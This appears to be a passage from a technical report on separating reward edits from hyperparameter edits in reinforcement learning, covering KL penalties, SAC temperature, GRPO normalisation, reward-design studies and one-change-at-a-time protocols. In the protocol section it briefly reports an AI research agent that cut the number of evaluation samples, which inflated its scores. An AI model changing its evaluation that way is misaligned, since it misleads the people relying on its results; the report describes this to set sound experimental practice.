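Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit to that limit. With a limit of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.4, doubling the reward doubles the gradient's length to 0.8, which clipping cuts to 0.5. The step grows by 25%, whereas doubling the learning rate would have doubled it. Under Adam, clipping shortens some gradients and not others, so rescaling the reward no longer scales the running averages by a single factor, and the reward scale affects training again.

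### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

When engineers train a language model with a KL penalty, they usually start from an objective of the form

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where y is a response to a given prompt, π_ref is the reference model and β is the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, gives

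$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) sets out this derivation and shows that the optimum is unique whenever β is positive. The reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so multiplying the reward by c has exactly the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c.

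For example, suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and a right one with probability 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy gives the right answer about 65% of the time. Doubling the reward or halving β raises this to 93%. Doubling both the reward and β leaves it at 65%.

This result describes the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. PPO-style and GRPO-style algorithms also optimise only approximations of this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a related equivalence. Replacing the reference model with the current policy k times during training should in theory lead to the same optimum as dividing β by k. In experiments, the two methods reached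 similar scores on the learned reward, but resetting the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward.

Reward scale and β are more closely matched than that. The same algebra applies as for the entropy bonus, so under plain gradient ascent the two edits differ only by a factor of c in the learning rate. Adam removes nearly all of that difference at every step, provided there is no critic or clipping to reintroduce it.

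### Temperature in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm often used for robots, includes the entropy bonus in its definition of a good policy, weighted by a coefficient τ called the temperature. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected future total of rewards and entropy bonuses after that action. Multiplying both the reward and τ by c multiplies Q by c and leaves the policy unchanged. Scaling the reward by c therefore changes the optimal policy in the same way as dividing the temperature by c.

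It is hard to say whether tuning the reward scale is a reward edit or a hyperparameter edit. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the reward scale as the only hyperparameter that needed tuning, and interprets it as the inverse of the temperature. When the rewards were too small, the policy became almost uniform and failed to use them.

A later version, described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), adjusts the temperature automatically. It replaces the fixed bonus with a constraint, so the algorithm maximises the reward while keeping average entropy at or above a target. The algorithm raises τ when entropy falls below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. Doubling the reward doesn't change which policy solves this problem. It only doubles the temperature that enforces the constraint. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters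 for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a study of underwater vehicles, says that the reward scale no longer needs tuning. The target entropy now sets the amount of randomness. A reward edit can still disturb a finite run because the temperature and the critic take time to adjust.

Whether the temperature is fixed or automatic matters when a language model writes the reward. In Ma, Subramanian and colleagues' *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model set the weight of each reward component and a modified SAC trained the racing agent. In any such system with a fixed temperature, doubling all the weights would also reduce exploration. With automatic temperature, the change would have little lasting effect.

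### Group-normalised advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their total rewards R:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\delta}$$

Multiplying the whole reward by c multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation by c, so the advantages stay the same except for the effect of δ. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses δ = 10⁻⁴, which matters only when the responses have almost identical rewards.

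The relative weights of the reward terms still matter. Suppose one response is correct but badly formatted, a second is wrong but well formatted, and a third is neither correct nor well formatted.

| Weights (correctness, format) | Total rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

Doubling both reward weights changes nothing, but doubling only the correctness weight removes the encouragement for the well-formatted wrong answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In that case, changing the weights has an effect only if it changes which response has the higher reward, or creates or breaks a tie.

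Normalisation also affects whether rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing β. If the program normalises the reward and then subtracts the KL penalty, rescaling the reward has no effect, but changing β still changes training. If it subtracts the penalty before normalising, only the ratio of reward scale to β matters, so multiplying the reward by c is again the same as dividing β by c.

Some variants drop the division by the standard deviation. The advantages then scale with the reward, so the earlier results for plain gradient ascent and Adam apply again. Dropping the division is also a substantial edit in itself. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to call software tools and found that 76.33% of outputs were correctly formatted with ordinary GRPO and 0% without the division, averaged over five runs per method. But *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality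 in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

GDPO normalises each reward term within the group before adding up the weighted terms. Suppose an engineer changes the unit of a length penalty from tokens to thousands of tokens. Under GRPO, this divides the penalty's influence by 1,000. Under GDPO, normalisation cancels the change, but dividing the weight on the normalised term by 1,000 would still reduce the penalty's influence. The effect of the factor therefore depends on where in the code the engineer applies it.

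### The double status of the discount factor

In theory, the discount factor γ is part of the formal definition of the task. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* lists it there, next to the reward function, but tunes it together with the learning rate, as most practitioners do.

Changing γ to γ′ can be rewritten as a reward edit:

$$\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t} r_t=\sum_t \gamma^t\left[\left(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\right)^t r_t\right]$$

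Changing the discount factor from γ to γ′ gives the same return from the start of an episode as keeping γ and multiplying the reward at step t by (γ′/γ)^t. Under plain policy gradient, some of the effect of raising γ may also come from larger updates. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step, the return of a very long episode is 20 when γ = 0.95 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

Reward shaping ties the two together even more directly. Potential-based shaping adds

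$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is a rough score of how promising a state is. Over an episode, nearly all of these additions cancel, which is why they can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. But the formula contains γ. If an agent stays in a state with a potential of 10, it receives −0.5 per step when γ = 0.95 and −0.1 when γ = 0.99, so someone who edits only the discount factor has edited the reward as well.

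Leaving the old value in the shaping formula doesn't avoid this. If the formula still uses 0.95 while the agent trains with 0.99, the additions no longer cancel, and the remainder acts like a penalty of 0.04 × Φ(s′) at every step. The agent then loses reward for reaching promising states, which may change the optimal policy.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, found a case where shaping is equivalent to a change in learning rate. They used the agent's own value estimate as the potential, Φ = ηV, with η setting the strength. In TD(0), a basic method for learning V, each update is proportional to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). With shaping, the error becomes

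$$r+(1+\eta)\big(\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big)=(1+\eta)\left[\frac{r}{1+\eta}+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

The shaped update is the unshaped update with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the reward divided by 1 + η. On 40 Atari games, shaping raised the aggregate score from 45% to 60% of human level. Adamczyk and colleagues tried several values of η but kept the learning rate at 0.0001, so a different learning rate might have achieved some of that gain without shaping. The equivalence is not exact for the update rule used on Atari, so it is a reason to test other learning rates without shaping, but it does not explain the gain.

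### Checking for equivalent edits

Before any experiment on a double edit, the engineer should check which reward edits are equivalent to hyperparameter edits under the algorithm in use. To do this, the engineer can write down the update rule, substitute the reward edit, and see whether some hyperparameter edit gives the same expression. The results below are for the most common reward edit, multiplying the whole reward by a constant c.

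| Training method | Equivalent hyperparameter edit |
|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Learning rate × c |
| Plain policy gradient with an entropy bonus or KL penalty | Learning rate × c and coefficient ÷ c |
| Adam, with no other loss terms | Almost no change |
| Adam with an entropy bonus or KL penalty | Coefficient ÷ c, almost exactly |
| SAC with a fixed temperature | Temperature ÷ c, at the optimum |
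| SAC with automatic temperature | No change, at the optimum |
| GRPO with any KL penalty kept outside the advantage | Almost no change |

The policy-gradient and Adam rows assume no critic and no gradient clipping. Real code often contains both, so a short test is worthwhile. For plain policy gradient, the engineer can double the reward, halve the learning rate and run a few updates with the original seed. Doubling and halving ordinary floating-point numbers is exact, so if the program is deterministic, the parameters should match the original run to the last digit. If they don't, something else in the program depends on the reward scale. When two changes are only approximately equivalent, their runs will diverge over time, so the engineer can compare the first few updates instead.

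Most reward edits change both the overall scale and the relative weights. If the racing car's weights go from 1 and −5 to 2 and −5, their absolute values add up to 7 instead of 6, and the share on speed rises from 1/6 to 2/7. An engineer who separates the two changes can hold the scale fixed, or group it with the hyperparameter it duplicates, and test the relative weights as a separate edit. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* separated them when tuning SAC by holding the sum of the absolute weights constant and giving the overall scale its own setting. When the search also covered the hyperparameters, a simulated four-legged robot achieved a median score of 8,199 with this separation and 7,625 without it. On a humanoid robot, the difference was not statistically significant.

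## How strongly rewards and hyperparameters depend on each other

Most reward edits are not equivalent to any hyperparameter change, so their interaction with the hyperparameters has to be measured in experiments. If interactions were always close to zero, an engineer could test each edit once, on its own, and add up the results. Two studies from before 2025 measured interactions directly on small simulated tasks, and both found cases where they were large. Newer evidence from language models mostly concerns one hyperparameter, the clipping range, and researchers still disagree about what it does.

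### Ranking 5,196 reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked whether a reward function that works well with one set of hyperparameters also works well with another. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define a reward function. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that plainly favour drinking forever, which left 5,196 reward functions.

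They trained 10 agents on every reward function using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. They scored each reward function by the task metric summed over all of training, so quick learning counted as well as a good final policy.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ. It is the share of pairs of reward functions that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The last column below converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

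| Settings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

Based on these figures, knowing that reward A beat reward B at a learning rate of 0.25 predicts the winner at 0.05 only slightly better than chance.

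Some of the disagreement must be noise, because averages over 10 agents are uncertain, and this uncertainty lowers the correlation even if the true rankings are identical. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary noise could not explain all of the disagreement. If scores were normally distributed and the true rankings agreed perfectly, the seed noise of a single agent would have to be six or seven times the true spread between reward functions to lower τ to 0.12. If the noise were only twice the spread, correcting for it would raise τ from 0.12 to about 0.17.

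But the scores were not normally distributed. If many of the 5,196 reward functions fail about equally badly, chance decides their order, and τ can be low even when the same rewards rank highest in each ranking. Training a second batch of 10 agents at the same settings and comparing the two rankings would show how much the order varies by chance. The main text reports no such check, so it is hard to say how much of the low correlation is due to chance.

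The evidence is firmer for individual reward functions. Booth and colleagues picked those whose scores differed most between settings and trained 1,000 more agents on each. One gives 0.1 at each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Its average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8 (90% bounds). All the differences they retested were statistically significant. They also compared the best reward function for one setting with the top three from another, again over 1,000 trials. The best function did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

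These reruns used fresh agents, so lucky seeds in the first round cannot explain their results. The results establish that large interactions exist in this task, but not how common they are, because Booth and colleagues reran only selected reward functions.

The hyperparameter changes were also large. Food and water can be 16 steps apart on the 6 × 6 grid, and with a discount factor of 0.5, a reward that far away counts for less than 0.002% of its value. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98 should produce a smaller interaction. The fivefold change in learning rate is closer to what people try in practice, and it gave a τ of only 0.11.

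A smaller experiment compared 107 reward functions under Q-learning and three deep RL algorithms. Correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, except for a correlation of 0.25 between PPO and A2C, which both adjust a policy with the help of a critic. All of these results come from one gridworld, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. Its reward functions are also defined by only four numbers, so they can express little of the shaping that engineers use on robots.

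### Experts who changed everything at once

In the same study, thirty participants from four American universities, mostly PhD students with RL experience, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and hyperparameters for the gridworld. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average and could change anything between attempts, so they often changed the reward and hyperparameters together. Their scores therefore could not show whether a participant had rejected a good reward function because of the algorithm or hyperparameters used with it.

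Booth and colleagues dealt with this by discarding the experts' algorithms and hyperparameters. They retrained every reward function that each expert had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN (a deep version of Q-learning) with fixed hyperparameters. They said that an expert had overfitted the reward if some rejected reward function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points on at least one of the three algorithms, averaged over 10 trials. By that definition, 15 of 22 experts had overfitted. (The other eight had tried only one reward function or had submitted one that failed even in easy layouts.)

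The retest changes only the reward, so it shows how the rewards compare at the standard settings but not at the expert's own. It therefore can't distinguish an expert who chose the best reward for their own hyperparameters, which would be overfitting in the usual sense, from one who chose badly. The criterion is also easy to meet. With about three rejected rewards and three algorithms, a typical expert faced around nine comparisons and had to lose only one of them badly.

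One participant's case suggests another explanation, the scale of the reward. The expert tried a reward function with the values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with DDQN in the retest, but submitted one with the values −5, 15, 5 and 100, which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted values by 100 gives −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, which is close to the rejected reward. Much of the gap may therefore come from making the reward about a hundred times larger without changing the learning rate. If so, a different learning rate might have made the submitted reward perform well.

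Some reward functions were wrong regardless of the hyperparameters. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% of the experts had submitted a reward function whose optimal policy did the task properly. The reward alone is enough to explain the other experts' failures, and better tuning would only have helped the agent learn the wrong behaviour.

### Landscapes of one weight and one hyperparameter

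*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* concluded that fixing the reward first and tuning everything else afterwards may be a mistake. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, from 2024, tested the alternative on simulated robots and a lunar lander. It treats tuning as a problem with two levels: an outer search chooses configurations by their task metric, and an inner level trains an agent on each one. With Y(r, h) again standing for the average task metric, there are three versions of the outer problem:

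$$\max_h Y(r_{\text{old}},h) \qquad \max_r Y(r,h_{\text{old}}) \qquad \max_{r,h} Y(r,h)$$

An experiment can tune only the hyperparameters, only the reward, or both together. The reward that works best with the old hyperparameters is also the best overall only if rewards and hyperparameters depend on each other so weakly that changing the hyperparameters doesn't change which reward is best.

The study mapped how pairs of settings affect the lunar lander, a probe that has to land as quickly as possible. For each map, it varied one reward weight and one PPO hyperparameter and kept everything else at its baseline value. It tested 100 values of each with 10 seeds per combination, which makes 100,000 training runs per map. The reward weights were those on distance from the landing platform, speed and tilting. The hyperparameters were the learning rate, the discount factor and λ, which sets how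 many steps of observed rewards go into an advantage estimate before the critic's prediction is used for the rest.

The best distance weight changed a great deal with the hyperparameters, and the region of good settings had an irregular shape with some sharp edges. The best speed weight changed less. The best tilting weight hardly changed and was mostly near zero, which suggests that the tilting term does little for training. Some ranges of reward weights gave poor results at every value of the hyperparameter being varied, so adjusting that hyperparameter alone could not have produced good results.

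In the same maps, the best discount factor and the best λ shifted strongly with the distance weight, but the best learning rate hardly depended on any of the three reward weights. An engineer working on this lander could probably have tuned the learning rate once and kept it through several reward edits, but keeping the same discount factor would have been riskier.

Each map shows only two settings. When the study later tuned all the settings together, the best configurations often fell partly outside the good regions of the maps. The study attributes this to dependence on the other settings, which had also changed. A test of one weight against one hyperparameter can therefore miss interactions among three or more settings.

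### Gains from tuning one side or both

The larger experiments compared the three kinds of tuning with the baseline. All used DEHB, an evolutionary search method that gives many configurations a short training run and only the promising ones a full run. The study repeated each search five times and retrained each winner with 10 new seeds. The scores in the table are medians. Ant is a four-legged robot and Humanoid is a two-legged one, and both are scored on distance walked. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans a table.

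| Task and algorithm | Baseline | Reward tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 | +339 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 | −859 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 | +17 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 | −3 |
| Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 | +45 |
| Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 | −16 |

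The last column is this report's own calculation from the study's medians and does not appear in the study. For Humanoid with PPO, tuning the reward alone gained 268 and tuning the hyperparameters alone gained 630. These add up to 898, but tuning both together gained 1,237, which is 339 more. The signs are reversed for the lander so that a plus always means joint tuning did better than the sum of the separate gains.

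With SAC on the same Humanoid robot, the separate gains of 2,011 and 1,608 add up to 3,619, but tuning both together gained only 2,760. The two searches seem to have fixed some of the same weaknesses. The interaction's change of sign between PPO and SAC can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the reward search for SAC also covered the overall reward scale and the one for PPO did not. In both cases the interaction is about 30% of the joint gain, which is too large to ignore when dividing credit between rewards and hyperparameters.

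These numbers compare the best settings each search found, so they measure whether the benefits of two searches add up. They don't measure the interaction between two fixed edits, because each search chose its own settings and the reward in the "both tuned" column is generally not the one in the "reward tuned" column. For a particular pair of edits, the interaction could be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

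The interaction estimates are also noisy. Each search could have returned roughly the baseline settings, so a perfect search should not have finished below the baseline. Yet reward tuning with PPO made the lander 14 steps slower and lowered Ant's score by 79 points. A second set of searches penalised configurations whose results varied a lot between episodes. The same arithmetic on the medians from those searches gives +490 for Humanoid with PPO and −298 with SAC, so the signs stay the same but the sizes change considerably. For the lander with PPO, the interaction drops from +45 to 0. The Humanoid results are reasonable evidence of an interaction, but the lander figures are not reliable.

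Joint tuning had far more settings to search than tuning only the rewards or only the hyperparameters, but it had the same budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC. In the SAC experiments, it usually matched the best result from separate tuning after about a third of the budget, although it needed two-thirds on Wipe with the variance penalty. By the end, joint tuning had matched or beaten both kinds of separate tuning everywhere except on Ant with PPO and no variance penalty, where it scored 8,049 and tuning only the hyperparameters scored 8,111.

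Random reward weights did surprisingly well when DEHB tuned the hyperparameters around them. On Humanoid, this combination reached 5,112 with PPO and 5,913 with SAC, more than DEHB achieved by tuning the hyperparameters for the default reward. The default weights may have limited performance, and many other weights may work well once the hyperparameters suit them.

The choice of metric could have reversed the conclusion on Wipe. The robot arm trained with jointly tuned rewards and hyperparameters cleaned better than the one with only its hyperparameters tuned (136 against 132), but it scored lower on the task's default reward (127 against 134). The default reward gives credit for staying in contact with the table, so an arm that never quite finishes can score higher than one that cleans quickly.

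### Evidence that interactions are often mild

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied up to 11 hyperparameters of three RL algorithms, with five seeds per setting. Nearly every hyperparameter could strongly affect the result. More reassuringly, they saw "almost no complex interaction patterns" when they plotted performance against combinations of hyperparameters on two simple control tasks, Pendulum and Acrobot. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task.

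This is evidence against the idea that everything in RL depends on everything else. If the finding held more widely, an engineer who changed two hyperparameters at once could often add up their separately measured effects. The paper's tuning results on Acrobot are consistent with this, because DEHB reached almost the same score whether it tuned one, three or all 11 of PPO's hyperparameters. On Pendulum, however, DEHB did worse with the larger searches than when it tuned only SAC's learning rate.

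The result is weaker evidence for reward edits, because Eimer and colleagues did not vary the reward weights and their interaction plots cover only two easy tasks. The plots also average over the settings not on the axes, which can hide interactions that point in opposite directions in different parts of the search space.

Another of their findings suggests the opposite. The most important hyperparameter for PPO was the learning rate on Acrobot, the clipping range on Pendulum and λ on a gridworld. How much a hyperparameter matters therefore depends on the task, and the reward is part of the task. These tasks differ in much more than their rewards, so the finding does not prove that a small change in reward weights would also change which hyperparameter matters most. But it does make it unsafe to assume that hyperparameters tuned for one reward will suit a very different one.

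The two findings can both be right. Hyperparameters may interact mildly with one another under a fixed reward, while the discount factor interacts strongly with a reward term that changes how far ahead the agent needs to plan. The lander maps are consistent with this, since the distance weight depended strongly on the hyperparameters and the tilting weight hardly at all. How much rewards and hyperparameters interact therefore depends on what the particular edits do, so an engineer can't rely on one general figure.

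### Random rewards and the clipping rule

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that a hyperparameter can make a meaningless reward improve a language model. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. When they gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

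A random reward does not favour any answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the upward and downward pushes on any kind of answer should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues proposed that the clipping rule prevents this cancellation. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model chooses with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens reach their limit sooner, so random pushes would gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

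One such habit, writing Python code, was useful for this model even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were correct more often than those without it. After training on random rewards, the share rose above 90%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a similarly useful habit, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

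If the clipping explanation is right, the random reward and clipping interact in an extreme way, since the reward raises the score only when clipping is active. Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the batch used for each update, or collecting fewer answers at a time. The last two leave only one update per set of answers, so the policy never moves far enough for clipping to act. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement over 650 steps. But changing the batch sizes also affects training in other ways, and their unclipped runs varied widely with the seed, some improving and others getting worse. The paper's June 2025 abstract left the mechanism to future work, while the revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation.

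In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with several runs each with and without clipping, and got nearly the opposite result. Unclipped runs often improved, and clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs with this model. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation, which compares typical sizes. Random contributions tend to cancel over hundreds of updates, whereas even a small bias accumulates if it always points the same way.

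Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters instead. Suppose 16 answers to a problem include n correct ones. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

$$\frac{n(16-n)}{16}$$

Random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, with a variance of n(16 − n)/64, where n is the number of correct answers. The variance is 1 when eight answers are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. The lower variance helps explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve, because the average push towards correct answers is zero for any n.

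Their experiments also show a different role for clipping. The accuracy of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. The same model also improved with clipping. Clipping may therefore strongly affect the outcome of a long run without causing the gain, and an engineer who compared the two settings at step 100 would have missed that later effect.

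A third explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems during its original training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that the improved Llama model shows contamination is not the cause. But they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated, so it can't rule contamination out. A smaller Qwen model that may also be contaminated did not make similar gains, which suggests only that contamination alone is not enough.

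*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Comparing results between laboratories therefore has the same double-edit problem as changing rewards and hyperparameters in one iteration. A convincing test would train the same models with the same prompts, with and without clipping, over many seeds, and score them on problems written after the models' original training.

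Engineers who edit rewards for such models can train a control with random rewards under the same hyperparameters as the new reward, even before the mechanism is understood. On MATH-500, subtracting the control's gain reduces the gain attributable to correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7 at those settings. If the engineers then change the clipping range, they have to retrain the control too, because its score may change as much as the score of the model trained with the real reward.

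## Changing the reward and the hyperparameters in alternate iterations

The simplest way to avoid a double edit is to change only the reward in one iteration and only the hyperparameters in the next, deciding after each whether to keep the change. With this alternating design, the engineer can distinguish World A from World B, which is impossible with a double edit. The design fails in World C, where each edit alone lowers the score but the two together raise it.

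### The protocol

1. Choose the task metric, the test conditions, the length of training and the number of seeds, and leave them alone for the whole project.
2. Train the current configuration on several seeds. The average score is the baseline.
3. Edit only the reward, and train the new configuration on the same number of seeds.
4. Keep the edit if its average beats the baseline by a margin chosen beforehand. Otherwise restore the old reward.
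5. Edit only the hyperparameters of the surviving configuration, and compare the result with that configuration's score, not with the original baseline.
6. Return to step 3 with a new reward edit.

Agents break Step 1, even though it sounds obvious. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reduced the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores. The paper's standing instructions to agents forbid any change to the evaluation and require exactly one change per experiment.

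Step 2 measures how much scores vary when nothing has been changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to check a ruler's precision. In that project, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from test sampling, which most reports use for their error bars.

The agent in *ADMET-EvO* (2026), which improves models that predict drug properties, follows a protocol much like this one. It may edit the input features, the model or the data, but only one at a time, and it keeps the other two fixed, along with the evaluator and the baseline. Before each run it writes down both configurations, the metric, the seeds, the budget and the decision rule. It can also return "inconclusive" or use a turn to repeat a run. Both options are useful for step 4, because a small gain over five seeds is often not enough reason to keep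 or discard an edit.

Some changes only make sense together. *Pro² Agent* (2026) rejects changes to several variables at once unless they are necessary, as when a different network needs a different learning rate. A reward a hundred times larger may also need a different learning rate. The engineer is then comparing two combinations of reward and learning rate, and should record the comparison that way.

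### What each step identifies

Each comparison identifies the simple effect of changing either the reward or the hyperparameters while the other stays at its current setting. The first comparison always gives Y10 − Y00. The second depends on whether the engineer kept the reward edit.

| Decision on the reward edit | Second comparison | Configuration never trained |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Y11 − Y10, the hyperparameter edit under the new reward | Y01 |
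| Discard | Y01 − Y00, the hyperparameter edit under the old reward | Y11 |

In World A, the reward edit raises the score from 60 to 75, and the hyperparameter edit then adds nothing. In World B, the reward edit adds nothing, and the hyperparameter edit then raises the score to 75. The engineer now knows which edit to credit in each world. The interaction between the edits remains unknown because one of the four scores, the one for the hyperparameter edit alone, is missing.

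### When both edits fail alone

World C starts at 60. The reward edit alone gives 55, so the engineer discards it. The hyperparameter edit alone gives 58, so the engineer discards that too and never runs the combination, which scores 75. Reversing the order or adding seeds doesn't help, because each edit alone really does lower the score.

A noisier comparison can lead the engineer to the better combination. With one run per configuration, a standard deviation of 5 points and a new baseline run each time, the hyperparameter edit beats the baseline by luck about 39% of the time. Once it is in place, the reward edit adds 17 points, so the engineer almost always keeps it. But luck can also make the engineer keep edits that lower the score whatever they are combined with. The engineer could instead deliberately tolerate small losses for an iteration or two. With a tolerance of 3 points, the engineer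 would keep the hyperparameter edit at 58 and then reach 75 by adding the reward edit. If no gain had followed, the engineer would have to remember to undo the hyperparameter edit.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe the same weakness in a project outside RL. Their agent made about a hundred single changes to an image classifier and kept a change only if accuracy improved. During one stretch it rejected 23 of 29 changes. They point out that this rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing and rules out combining two ideas that failed separately. They suggest reserving a minority of experiments for trying such pairs or returning to an earlier version, but they have not tested this. Without those experiments, it is hard to know whether the agent had run out of good changes or was stuck in a place like World C.

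Changing one thing at a time can mislead only when the changes interact strongly. An agent working for Zimmer and colleagues tested two changes to an optimiser for language models. One improved the result by about 3%, the other by about 2%, and both together by about 5%, so testing them one at a time lost nothing.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

Training from scratch after every edit takes a lot of compute, so many engineers resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained agent. The edited run then has more training behind it than the baseline. Suppose the robot scores 60 at the checkpoint and 64 after a reward edit and another million steps. If the unedited robot would have reached 66 with the same extra training, the edit lowered the final score by 2 points, even though the score rose 4 points from the checkpoint.

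One remedy is to restart every configuration from scratch. The other is to continue an unchanged copy from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps and compare the edited copy with it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) shows how to continue a run fairly by restoring the learning-rate schedule, step counter, random-number generator states and training data order, then varying only the randomness after the checkpoint. Several such continuations show how much chance affects the rest of the run. But they share the same training up to the checkpoint, so they count as a single seed for that part.

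Even with a control, the comparison measures the effect of switching rewards partway through training. A trained policy may explore too little to find behaviour that scores well under the new reward, and the critic has learned to predict the old one. The result is relevant to someone who plans to continue from that checkpoint, but it may differ from Y10 − Y00, which compares whole training runs.

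Resuming can also create a double edit by accident. In the system that Tang and colleagues built, a control file lists every setting that differs from its value at launch, so an earlier change left out of a new file reverts to its launch value. If an agent had raised the KL coefficient and later wrote a file that changed only the grader, it would change the reward and undo a hyperparameter edit in the same step. Comparing the complete configurations before and after each edit catches this. It also helps to record where each checkpoint came from. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for training language models, every checkpoint points to its parents, so an engineer can trace a score through all the earlier stages of training.

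### Inflated baselines

An alternating design reuses its baseline across iterations, so if a lucky run is mistaken for an improvement and becomes the baseline, it affects every later candidate. *AutoLR* (2026) calls this the "KEEP ratchet".

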